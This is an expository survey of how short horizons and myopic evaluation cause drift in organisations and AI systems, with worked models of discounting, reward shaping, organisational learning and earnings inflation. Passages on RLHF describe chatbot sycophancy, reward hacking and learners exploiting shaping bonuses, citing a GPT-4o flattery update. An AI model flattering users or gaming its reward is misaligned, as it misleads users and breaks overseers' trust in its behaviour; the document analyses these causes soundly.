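# Short optimisation horizons and myopic evaluation as causes of drift in institutions and AI systems

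## What a short horizon is and how it leads to drift

A factory manager who skips maintenance to meet this month's production target usually meets it. Output rises because mechanics don't stop the machines, and the maintenance bill falls. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call the time before the neglect reduces output a "grace period". The machines keep wearing during this period, and months later they stand idle more often and produce more scrap. By then the manager has met several targets, and each decision to postpone maintenance looked sensible on the figures available at the time.

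Writers on management and on artificial intelligence (AI) trace such cases to a short horizon. The horizon is how far ahead people count an action's consequences when they reward or judge it. These writers argue that a system that learns from results, such as a company, a ministry or a chatbot, can drift when its horizon is too short. Drift is a gradual departure from an intended goal through steps that each looked acceptable, or even like an improvement, at the time.

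In their much-cited paper *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) argue that organisations that learn from experience tend to overlook the long run, the larger picture and their own failures. A firm overlooks failures because it settles into the work it does well, fails less and less often there, and then underrates its chance of failing at anything else. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about chatbots in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that developers who train chatbots on people's on-the-spot ratings and comparisons are assuming that what a user prefers now is a reliable proxy for what will benefit that user over time. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people reward in place of the goal itself. Denton and colleagues argue that this training can worsen the harms they fear, such as loss of skill and emotional dependence, though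 they do not consider it the only cause.

### Three faults that can occur separately

People who complain about short-termism often treat three different faults as one: failing to trace a delayed result to the action that caused it, rewarding only immediate performance, and judging each interaction without considering its effect on everything around it. The neglected factory can easily have all three, so simpler cases are better for telling them apart.

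Chess shows that results can be hard to trace to decisions even when the horizon is long. A program that learns the game only from wins and losses has a horizon as long as the game, but it cannot tell directly which moves won. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem. His example was a win that involves a million decisions. Each decision could get a millionth of the credit, but that works only where the decisions are largely independent of one another, and machines built that way are weak problem-solvers. For harder problems, Minsky wanted a more local definition of success, with rewards for reaching subgoals along the way. But a subgoal is itself a proxy. A program that earns points for capturing pieces learns faster than one that waits for the final result, but it may also learn to capture pieces when it should be defending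 its king.

A supervisor at a car company described a case of immediate-only reward to Repenning and Sterman. Team leaders had to reach their "pack counts", a target for output. On a bad day, someone could tell them that a fifth of what they made was garbage and that they should stop the line and fix the problem. They would reply that they could not make the count without running flat out. They knew what was wrong, but the benefit of a repair would have come later, and they were judged on the current count. That count covered the output of the whole line, so the problem was not that one decision was scored in isolation.

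Judging each department in isolation can leave out the harm it does to others, even when that harm is immediate. Levinthal and March describe firms in which the marketing and production departments each try out their own strategies, while the firm evaluates each department's strategies as if they had no effect on the other. If marketing promises customers a special colour, for example, the paint shop might lose a shift that same day to the changeover. Everyone would know what caused the loss, but it wouldn't appear in marketing's sales figures, which would still look excellent.

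Firms often separate their departments on purpose, because when several units change what they do at the same time, nobody can work out which change produced which result. Separation lets each unit learn from its own experiments, so judging units in isolation is partly a way to address the credit-assignment problem. Levinthal and March describe a trade-off in which tightly coupled organisations are good at noticing errors but poor at finding their causes, while loosely coupled ones find causes more easily but keep knowledge of the error local.

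The faults also reinforce one another. A manager who sees an operator turning out defective parts tends to blame the operator, who is nearby, when the cause may be a maintenance procedure that failed months ago. The manager then puts pressure on the workers. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, each worker must find six more productive hours a week. The workers get two by cutting breaks and idle time, and the other four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, credits all of it to effort, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. The natural lesson is to press harder next time, because the harm from dropping training and improvement work has not yet appeared in the results.

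### The terms of reinforcement learning

Much of the vocabulary for these faults comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set out the standard terms in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, and each action may change the environment's state. The reward is the feedback signal the agent receives after an action. A policy is the agent's rule for what to do in each state. The goal of learning is to find a policy that earns as much total reward as possible over an episode, which is one complete run of the task.

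In this technical literature, the horizon is the length of the episode. Designers can effectively shorten it without ending the episode early by using a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the present step counts, and the agent practises myopic optimisation, which means it adjusts its behaviour to raise the present reward and ignores the effect on later rewards. In myopic evaluation, by contrast, the judge assesses each decision, answer or period immediately and on its own, regardless of what the learner can foresee.

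Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. This is hard because results are delayed, some good outcomes come from luck, and many actions make little difference to how things end. Their survey covers credit across time but not the separate problem of credit among several agents. An organisation faces both, since it has to work out which department caused a loss as well as which year's decision did.

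A local optimum is a way of acting that no small change can improve, even though a very different way would do better. Minsky explained it with hill-climbing, a method in which a machine tries small adjustments to its settings, moves in whichever direction raises its score most steeply, and stops when no adjustment helps. The machine will stop at the top of a small hill even if there is a much higher one across the valley. Minsky thought plateaus were a worse problem. On hard problems, most small changes don't affect the score at all, so the machine wanders with no slope to follow.

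A short horizon can create a local optimum that a longer one would remove. Repairs, for example, take hours from production at first and raise output later. They increase total output over a year but reduce it over a week, so a manager who only makes changes that improve the weekly figures will not schedule them.

A short horizon can still be reasonable. A firm that goes bankrupt in May gains nothing from a sound plan for December, and Levinthal and March accept that the need to survive in the short run limits any concern for the future. Early results are also easier to interpret, because less has happened since the action. How long a horizon should be depends on when an action's harmful effects appear and whether anyone can still recognise them by then.

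### How chatbots learn from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

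In RLHF, an episode usually consists of one question and one answer. The model answers, receives a score, and goes on to an unrelated question. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) compares this to earlier work on machine translation, which treated an entire translated sentence as a single action. If an action has no effect on the next situation, the learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. The horizon in this form of RLHF is therefore short because the episode ends, not because of discounting. A higher discount factor would change nothing, since there are no later steps.

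Suppose a chatbot praises a poor business plan and the user loses money on it the following year. The loss falls outside the episode, after the rating has already influenced training. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts do not support it, therefore seems to come partly from a short horizon, but part of it may have another source. A rater who knows the plan is bad but enjoys agreement would reward flattery over any horizon. The same caution applies to reward hacking in general, which means earning high reward by behaviour the designer did not want. Reward hacking can take many steps to set up or fit inside one answer. A longer horizon can correct only the faults that depend on later consequences.

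Designers can account for later consequences without waiting years for each reward. They can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. They can use hindsight feedback, in which a person rates an answer after seeing its real or simulated consequences. Or they can use non-myopic approval, in which an overseer forecasts how useful an action will be later and gives that forecast as the immediate reward. All of these depend on an accurate prediction or simulation, except hindsight feedback based on real consequences.

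RLHF is also only one part of how developers now train a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of a good reply, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A fault in a chatbot may come from any of these.

### Short-horizon training and short-sighted agents

A training process has a short horizon when it rewards each step or brief episode without crediting earlier actions for later rewards. An agent is short-sighted when it chooses without considering distant consequences. A short training horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient to produce a short-sighted agent.

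A chess coach might score each move as soon as it is played, by how much it improves the pupil's chance of winning. The training horizon is then a single move, because a defeat on move forty doesn't lower the score for move ten. But the pupil who scores best will still be one who looks far ahead, since the coach's judgement takes into account what is likely to follow. Conversely, a program rewarded only for winning whole games may learn a simple rule, such as taking any undefended piece, and not look ahead at all. The team leaders with their pack counts were, like the pupil, able to think beyond the period they were scored on, but their reward gave them no reason to act on what they expected after the shift ended.

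AI researchers use the word "myopic" in different ways. Some call a model myopic if it optimises only for outcomes within the current training episode. An episode can contain many steps, so such a model may still plan many steps ahead.

The distinction matters because some AI safety researchers want short training horizons. They argue that an agent has less incentive to learn a harmful multi-step plan if it gains nothing from later steps. Their argument allows the agent to consider long-term effects, but it requires an overseer who can judge in advance which actions will turn out well. Critics doubt that overseers can do this for difficult work. For example, a speech is easier to judge after hearing the audience's response than from the draft.

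### Drift, changed goals and changed surroundings

In the simplest form of drift, behaviour moves away from a goal that does not change. The factory's owners and manager want reliable production throughout. In other cases, the goal itself changes. Minsky imagined a learning machine with an extra unit that learns which signals tend to precede a reward, then issues its own rewards when those signals appear. Such a machine could work through long problems without waiting for its trainer. But if further signals become linked to the earlier ones, and still more to those, the machine may end up pursuing signals that have little to do with what the trainer wanted. Minsky warned that its values "may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

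Something similar can happen in a company. Repenning and Sterman describe firms that promote the people who rescue late projects. Those people become senior managers and favour others like themselves, until people at the firm value rescues more than the upkeep that would have made them unnecessary. Tying bonuses to longer-term results may then not be enough, because the people who run the bonus scheme have also come to value rescues more.

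A system can also go wrong when its environment changes but its behaviour and goal do not. Levinthal and March describe organisations so well adapted to their old environment that a new one puts them at risk. Their example is Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T and then had to shut its plant for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. Such specialisation is linked to short horizons because each gain in efficiency brings an immediate benefit, while the loss of flexibility shows only later. Still, a poor result after a sudden market change is weak evidence of drift. One rough test is to restore the old conditions, or correct the reward, and see whether behaviour recovers. If it does not, the goal may have changed, although a stubborn habit can look much the same from outside.

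### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a formal model to prove that drift follows from certain assumptions, but not to show that any real firm or chatbot satisfies them. Laboratory experiments with people and training experiments with AI systems are better at isolating a cause, because researchers can change the timing of feedback and keep everything else the same. However, the tasks tend to be brief and artificial. Online platforms can randomly assign real users to different versions of a product for months at a time. This gives them causal evidence from ordinary life, though mostly about what they record, such as how often people come back.

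Field data from companies, universities and governments cover years of decisions with real money at stake, but organisations that adopt short-term targets may already differ from the rest, for instance because they were in trouble. Tests of AI agents can establish that an agent takes an early gain and is worse off later as a result, but not which part of its training is responsible. Follow-up studies of people who use AI assistants have a similar limitation, because a user may lose a skill for reasons unrelated to how the developer rewarded the model. Case reports, such as those on the space shuttle's O-ring seals and on the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, can reconstruct who knew what at each decision, but they lack an otherwise identical case with a longer horizon for comparison.

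## Mathematical models of short-horizon learning in machines and organisations

A discount factor turns the length of a horizon into a number, so one can calculate exactly when a short horizon changes what a learner does. Suppose a learner collects one reward per step: r₁ now, r₂ at the next step, and so on. Its discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

and its best policy is the one with the highest expected return from every state. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 10 at γ = 0.9 and only 2 at γ = 0.5. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use 1/(1 − γ) as the agent's planning horizon.

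### A machine that wears out

Imagine a machine that is either Good or Worn. At each step its operator chooses between two actions.

| State | Action | Pays now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Harvest | 10 | Worn |
| Good | Maintain | 8 | Good |
| Worn | Harvest | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 1 | Good |

Maintaining a good machine costs 2 at once, because it pays 8 instead of 10. From the next step on, the operator earns 8 a step where a worn machine would have paid 4. That extra 4 a step, starting one step late, has a discounted value of 4γ/(1 − γ). Maintaining is therefore better when

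4γ/(1 − γ) > 2, which means γ > 1/3.

Repairing a worn machine brings in the same extra 4 a step, but it costs 3 at once, because it pays 1 instead of 4. Repairing is better when

4γ/(1 − γ) > 3, which means γ > 3/7, or about 0.43.

The operator could also alternate, harvesting the good machine and then repairing it, for payments of 10, 1, 10, 1 and so on. This doesn't change either threshold, because alternating beats leaving the machine worn only when γ is above 1/2, and in that range maintaining beats alternating.

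An operator with γ = 0 compares only immediate payments, so it chooses 10 over 8 in Good and 4 over 1 in Worn. It harvests once for 10 and then earns 4 a step indefinitely, whereas maintenance would have kept paying 8. Its income per step halves even though it takes the highest immediate payment at every step. It is ahead only after the first step. Its total is 14 after two steps and 46 after ten, compared with 16 and 80 under maintenance.

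When γ is between 1/3 and 3/7, the operator maintains a good machine but never repairs a worn one. Suppose a manager with γ = 0.4 has maintained a machine for years, and then a bad quarter lowers γ to 0.2 for a single step. The manager harvests, and the machine wears. When γ returns to 0.4, the manager keeps harvesting for 4 a step and the machine stays worn permanently, because repairing it means giving up 3, whereas maintaining it meant giving up only 2. The manager's goal is the same as before, so a failure to recover once the pressure lifts is weak evidence that a goal has changed.

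Lengthening the horizon stops helping at some point. Lefebvre and Durand cite a proof that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. For the machine, this threshold is 3/7, so an operator with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves exactly like one with a discount factor of 0.5.

In other problems, γ = 0 does no harm. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the loss from planning only a short way ahead. One is action variation, which measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. The machine scores 2 because the operator's choice completely determines the next state. If action variation is 0, actions affect only the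 present reward, and an agent loses nothing by ignoring the future. Lefebvre and Durand give a related example of a recommender system whose later results do not depend on what it recommends now. This is a strong condition, and it fails if the recommendations change what people want to see next.

The machine example assumes that the operator knows all four payments and can see the machine's state, and that the payments measure what the owner wants. In the factories that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers often couldn't see the wear, so they would not have known what to repair with a higher γ alone.

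### Immediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An owner who cannot change the operator's horizon can change the payments instead. One way is reward shaping, which adds a reward for steps that the designer thinks lead towards the goal. Simple bonuses can backfire. If the owner adds 8 for every repair, repairing pays 9, and at any discount factor the operator does best by repeatedly wearing the machine out and repairing it, earning 10 and 9 on alternate steps. Excluding the bonus, this cycle earns an average of 5.5 a step, compared with 8 from maintenance. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a learner that earns a bonus at every step comes to favour longer runs and may put off finishing the task.

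In 1999 the computer scientists Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for how promising the state looks. On moving from state s to state s′, the learner receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The learner gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it slips back. Over a whole run, starting in state s₀, the extra rewards add up to

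[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighbouring brackets. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the learner started, not on what it did. Every policy's return falls by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, this holds even if the potential is wrong.

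With γ = 0.9, Φ(Good) = 7 and Φ(Worn) = 0, the machine's payments become 7.3 for maintaining and 3 for harvesting in Good, and 7.3 for repairing and 4 for harvesting in Worn. Wearing the machine out and repairing it no longer earns a bonus, because the discounted extra rewards over two steps total −1.33 whether the operator maintains twice or harvests and then repairs.

With these payments, even an operator who considers only the present will maintain and repair, because the potential already accounts for future rewards. It does so because 7 is the true difference in value between the two states at γ = 0.9. A good machine is worth 80 (8 a step forever) and a worn one 73 (1 now, then 80 discounted once).

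If the designer mistakenly reverses the potential, assigning 7 to Worn and 0 to Good, harvesting a good machine gives a shaped reward of 16.3 and maintaining it gives 8. An operator with γ = 0.9 still maintains, because later deductions cancel the gain. An operator with γ = 0 harvests, because it ignores those deductions. The guarantee covers only learners who discount later rewards at the rate used in the formula, and a myopic learner depends entirely on the designer's forecast. Non-myopic approval amounts to shaping with an overseer's forecast as the potential, so it depends on that forecast in the same way.

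In tasks that end, every final state must also have a potential of zero. If the potential for the chess program that earns points for captures is its lead in pieces, the program gains points when it captures a piece and loses points when it loses one. When the game ends, it loses the points for any lead it still has. Captures can then guide its learning without becoming worth more than the win.

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't necessarily help the learner find it sooner. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for instance by sending the learner to explore the wrong states. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with estimates of future reward based on the potential. Good initial estimates help by reducing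 the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following earlier work by Laud and DeJong, calls the reward horizon.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies the idea to proofs that a computer can check line by line. The ideal potential would be the true value of each partial proof. A learner would then be rewarded for valid steps, penalised at its first error and given nothing after that. Nobody has the true values, so the researchers used the formula as a guide to what a good step-by-step signal should look like and did not claim that its guarantee held.

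### Organisations that learn from what is near

Levinthal and March use no equations, but their argument concerns the same imbalance between early and late returns. An organisation can exploit, by using and refining what it already knows, or explore, by looking for something new. They observe that exploitation gives clearer, earlier and closer feedback. In what they call the success trap, an organisation that does more of whatever worked last time will tend to exploit more, get better at it through practice, and then find exploration even less attractive.

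Organisations become short-sighted through two habits that help them learn. They simplify by dividing a confusing world into parts small enough to understand, such as one department or one goal at a time. They also specialise, because when one part of the organisation adapts well, the others are under less pressure to adapt. Levinthal and March imagine a weapons manufacturer whose government cuts its military budget. The firm's operating managers respond by selling the same weapons to foreign armies. Their success gives the directors less reason to ask whether the firm should make something else.

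Firms favour the near future both in how they use power and in what they learn. A company powerful enough to set industry standards gets a lot of practice at imposing its plans on others and little at adjusting to theirs, which hurts it only if it later loses that power. Firms also can't know in advance which expertise they will need, and it is too late to acquire it once the need arises. They therefore tend to acquire knowledge they can use now.

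The neglect of distant places has a partly different cause. A firm that finds a better technology has borne the cost of its failed attempts, but its rivals can copy the result. Each firm may therefore do best by waiting to copy, and if they all wait, no firm finds a better technology. A firm with a discount factor close to 1 would have the same incentive to wait, so longer-term bonuses would not remove it.

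Organisations overlook failures partly because some of them are rare. Most people who work in nuclear safety never experience a major accident, and Levinthal and March expect them to become overconfident as a result. They expect scientists, who rarely see a major discovery, to underrate their chances of making one. Promotion adds to the problem because the people who rise to judge the organisation's risks have on average been luckier than they can expect to be in future.

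Levinthal and March also describe the opposite problem, a failure trap. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. An organisation that judges each idea early will drop it, try another, and drop that too. Short-term feedback can therefore cause too much change as well as too little. The argument assumes that organisations repeat what has recently worked and that the benefits of exploration arrive late. It contains no equations, so it cannot be used to calculate how large either effect should be.

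### March's model of mutual learning

March (1991) had already simulated one part of this argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. An organisation of 50 people has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts at 0 (no opinion) on every fact. Each person starts with a random belief of 1, 0 or −1 about each fact. People and the code learn from each other, and nobody observes reality directly.

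| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ | Chance per period that a person adopts the code's belief on a fact where they differ |
| p₂ | How readily the code learns from people who know more than it does |
| p₃ | Chance per period that a person leaves and a newcomer with random beliefs arrives |
| p₄ | Chance per period that a fact reverses |

The code learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it on some fact, the code keeps its old belief with probability (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and five of these people disagree while two agree, then k is 3 and the code keeps its belief with probability 1/8.

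March ran each version 80 times. With no staff turnover and no change in reality, the people and the code always ended up with identical beliefs, some of them false, and learning then stopped. On average, organisations whose members learned quickly from the code reached this point sooner but with less knowledge, because fast learners gave up their unusual beliefs before the code could learn the correct ones. Final knowledge was by far the highest when people learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from people.

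March compared organisations that mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) with organisations in which everyone learned at the mixture's average rate. The mixed organisations always finished with more knowledge. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit because they copied the improved code sooner. Nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly, so there may be too few slow learners if people choose their own speed.

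Turnover can substitute for slow learning. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but their beliefs differ from the code's, and some of those beliefs are correct. When members learned quickly, moderate turnover improved the code. Turnover mattered even more when reality changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each period and there was no turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to notice the changes. Replacing 10% of members each period kept the code moderately accurate throughout.

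The model contains no rewards and no discount factor. Its short-term pull arises because copying the code makes each person better informed straight away, while the loss of variety harms everyone later. Its most doubtful assumption is that the code can be updated from people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, although nobody can check beliefs against reality. Slow learners would not help a firm that listened mainly to employees who agreed with it.

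### Managers who inflate earnings that investors already discount

Everyone in March's model learns by copying, but short-term behaviour can also arise among people who calculate everything correctly. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) proved that managers would inflate earnings even when investors see through the inflation. Economists had often dismissed worries about short-termism on the ground that a rational stock market would see through inflated earnings, leaving managers no reason to inflate them.

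In the model, a firm's natural earnings have a lasting part that drifts slowly and a temporary part that is pure noise. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings. A manager can add an amount b to this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for example by serving clients less attentively or by raising prices and losing market share. Next year's earnings then fall by c(b). The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r, where r is the return shareholders require, and each further dollar costs more. A manager who cared only about the firm's long-run value would borrow nothing.

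Stein's manager also cares about today's share price, perhaps because of a possible takeover. The manager expects to sell a fraction π of his or her shares at the current price. Let α₀ be the weight investors put on this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. An extra dollar of earnings then raises the share price by α₀/r. The manager keeps borrowing until the cost of one more dollar equals the benefit, which happens when

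c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r].

Here c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. At π = 0 it equals 1 + r, and the manager borrows nothing. If r is 10%, π is 0.1 and α₀ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.83, so the manager gives up $1.83 next year to report one more dollar this year. Equivalently, the manager turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 83%, although shareholders would accept 10%.

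Investors are not fooled, because they work out how much every manager borrows from future earnings and correct for it. But they cannot see whether a particular manager has held back. If they expect each firm to have added $5 million, they subtract $5 million from every report, and an honest manager's firm looks $5 million poorer than it is. Managers would all be better off if none inflated earnings and investors made no correction, but then any one of them could gain by starting. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

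Much of this depends on the investment being hard to see. Investors can easily observe spending on a new factory, so managers have less to gain from cutting it. This makes the theory hard to test, because the investments that appear most clearly in company accounts are the ones managers are least likely to cut. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment, which is often cited as evidence against the theory, but Stein rejected that inference. If managers accept only projects with very high returns, any project they announce is good news, even if they have turned down many other worthwhile ones.

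Stein offers one suggestive case. In 1980 the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology firms, whose continuing losses did not appear in Analog's reported earnings until accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. This fits the model, but it is one company, and its managers may have had other reasons to cut back.

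The model also leaves out a benefit of shareholder pressure. The economist Michael Jensen argued that the threat of a takeover stops managers from spending money on projects that benefit only the managers. Stein agreed that such pressure can cut waste but doubted that it would cut only waste, since investors lack some of the information managers have.

*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) offers a rival explanation. In its model, managers know whether a fall in the firm's value will last, but investors do not. Managers who expect a quick recovery cut investment to raise earnings and so show that their firm is sound. Firms that are already clearly strong do not need to do this. The cuts still cost something, but they give investors accurate information, whereas in Stein's model investors learn nothing from the inflated earnings. An observer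 who saw only that a firm had cut investment could not tell which model applied. The paper also tests its predictions on company data.

### Planning with little data

A short horizon can also be an advantage, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They considered an agent that has to estimate from limited experience how its actions change the world, and then plans as if its estimates were correct. A long horizon magnifies errors in these estimates. If the agent overestimates income from some course of action by 1 per step, it overestimates the total by 2 at γ = 0.5 but by 100 at γ = 0.99.

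Jiang and colleagues separate the discount factor used for planning from the one used to evaluate the resulting policy. In their experiments, they fixed the evaluation factor at 0.99 and asked which planning factor would produce the best policy by that long-term standard.

When the states, actions and rewards are fixed but the effects of actions can vary in any way, the discount factor γ limits how many policies could be best. At γ = 0 only one can be, the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies could be best under some set of effects, and none drops out. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them are candidates, provided that the highest available reward is not the same in every state. An agent with little data and many candidates may choose one that looks good by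 luck, which statisticians call overfitting. A lower γ reduces overfitting by leaving fewer candidates.

They then prove an upper limit on the planning loss, which is how much worse the agent's policy is than the truly best one. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first comes from ignoring the future and shrinks to zero as the planning factor, γ, approaches the judging factor. The second comes from errors in the estimates. It grows with γ, at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², and falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The sum is often lowest at an intermediate planning factor, which moves towards longer horizons as data accumulate.

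Since an upper limit doesn't give the actual loss, Jiang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of experience. On average, the best planning factor was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern in the game RockSample, where the agent had an accurate simulator but too little computing time to explore it fully. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision, looking a moderate number of steps ahead worked better than looking further, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

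No single planning discount factor was best at every amount of data. An agent could get close to the best one by cross-validation, which means setting aside part of its experience, planning with the rest at several discount factors, and keeping the policy that does best on the part set aside. Jiang and colleagues caution that this test can be biased when data are scarce. A small sample makes the world look more predictable than it is, which may let a myopic policy score well.

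Lefebvre and Durand extended the analysis to agents that see only part of their situation, as most real agents do. Such an agent has less control over what it will observe next, and their results suggest that a short planning horizon may then harm its performance less. They acknowledge that part of their bound is quite loose.

These results support planning over short horizons, but they assume that someone still judges the outcome over the long run. For example, a manager with only two months of maintenance records may be wise not to rely on a ten-year forecast, but that doesn't mean the owners should judge the manager on monthly results.

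### Competition that rewards quick returns

*Why myopic policies persist?* (Rahmandad, 2007) instead models firms that understand their situation perfectly. A firm divides its investment between production, which earns money directly, and product development, which earns nothing itself but makes later investment in production more effective. The firm's abilities in both areas decay, with an average life of ten months. It can also improvise, for instance by buying another company's product, with fixed, moderate effectiveness.

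With a fixed budget of $1 million a month, the firm does best in the long run by spending 24% of it on development, but it may never discover this. With Rahmandad's parameter values, long-run profit is about $750,000 a month if the firm spends nothing on development, $450,000 if it spends 8%, and $1.35 million if it spends 24%. Profit falls at first because a small development team costs money and does no better than improvising. Zero is therefore a local optimum, and a firm that tries only small increases will conclude that development doesn't pay.

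The timing of profits can also mislead a firm. Rahmandad simulated one firm that raised its development share from 15% to 25% and another that cut its share from 35% to 25%. Both became more profitable and ended up with equal profits. But profits at the first firm fell initially and took about 20 months to return to their starting level, while profits at the second jumped and then slowly declined. Managers at the first firm might well abandon the change before it raised profits, while managers at the second would probably conclude that cutting development works.

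The results so far support the usual criticism of short-termism. Rahmandad then made the budget depend on the firm's own revenue. Production now brings in money early, which the firm can reinvest, and the best share for development drops from 24% to 9%. The local optimum at zero also disappears. But the firm can no longer recover from a fall in performance. In the simulations, any fall reduced investment, which reduced performance further.

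Competition for a market of fixed size can push the share spent on development even lower. When 101 firms each spent a different whole percentage, from 0% to 100%, the firm that spent nothing on development led after five months, but the 9% firm overtook it by about month 40. The 9% firm had time to catch up because it was gaining customers from many badly run rivals. With only six firms, all spending between 0% and 15%, the 9% firm lost too many customers early on, and a firm spending 3% won. When only two firms competed, the one that spent less on development always won.

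Rahmandad concludes that if firms anticipate each other's choices when setting their shares, they will all end up at zero. This rests on an analogy with a game in which players try to name a number well below the average, rather than on a full proof. In the six-firm simulation, however, the firm at zero lost. The conclusion also requires rational managers who see the market the same way, a market that does not grow, and budgets that closely follow revenue. A growing market gives firms time to build up development before competition tightens.

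If the model is even roughly right, low spending on development does not prove that a firm's managers have a short horizon. They may be looking far ahead and see that a slower strategy would not survive.

In a model from March's 1991 paper, competition has the opposite effect. Each organisation's performance is a random draw, and only the best performer wins. Against one rival, a higher average always improves an organisation's chances, and variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. With many rivals, an organisation that refines its routines may therefore raise its average but reduce its chance of coming first, because reliable performers seldom do exceptionally well. In Rahmandad's model, each month's sales pay for the next month's investment, and a firm that falls behind early has no lucky draw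 to help it recover.

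## Laboratory experiments with people who see only immediate results

Researchers have tested whether delayed losses mislead people by paying volunteers to play games in which an early gain causes a later loss. The researchers set the size and timing of the loss, so they know exactly how large a loss each decision causes.

### Quick coins and slow coins

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied melioration, the habit of choosing whichever option is more rewarding at the moment without allowing for the choice's effect on later rewards. *Melioration* (Herrnstein and Prelec, 1991) applied the idea to small, frequent decisions, such as how much to exercise or save. For example, skipping runs for a year does noticeable harm even though skipping one does not.

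*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which volunteers had 15 minutes to collect coins from a "money machine" on a computer screen. Pressing either of two keys released a coin worth one cent, and the volunteer had to wait for it to land before pressing again. One key was always two seconds quicker than the other, but each use of the quick key slowed later coins from both keys. If r is the share of the last ten presses that went to the quick key, the wait was 2 + 4r seconds for the quick key and 4 + 4r seconds for the slow one.

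| Quick presses among the last ten | Wait after pressing quick | Wait after pressing slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 10 | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |

A quick press saves two seconds immediately but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, a total of four seconds. Someone who always presses the slow key waits four seconds per coin and collects about 225 coins, while someone who always presses the quick key waits six seconds per coin and collects about 150. As with the machine that wears out, making the choice that is better at each step leads to a lower income.

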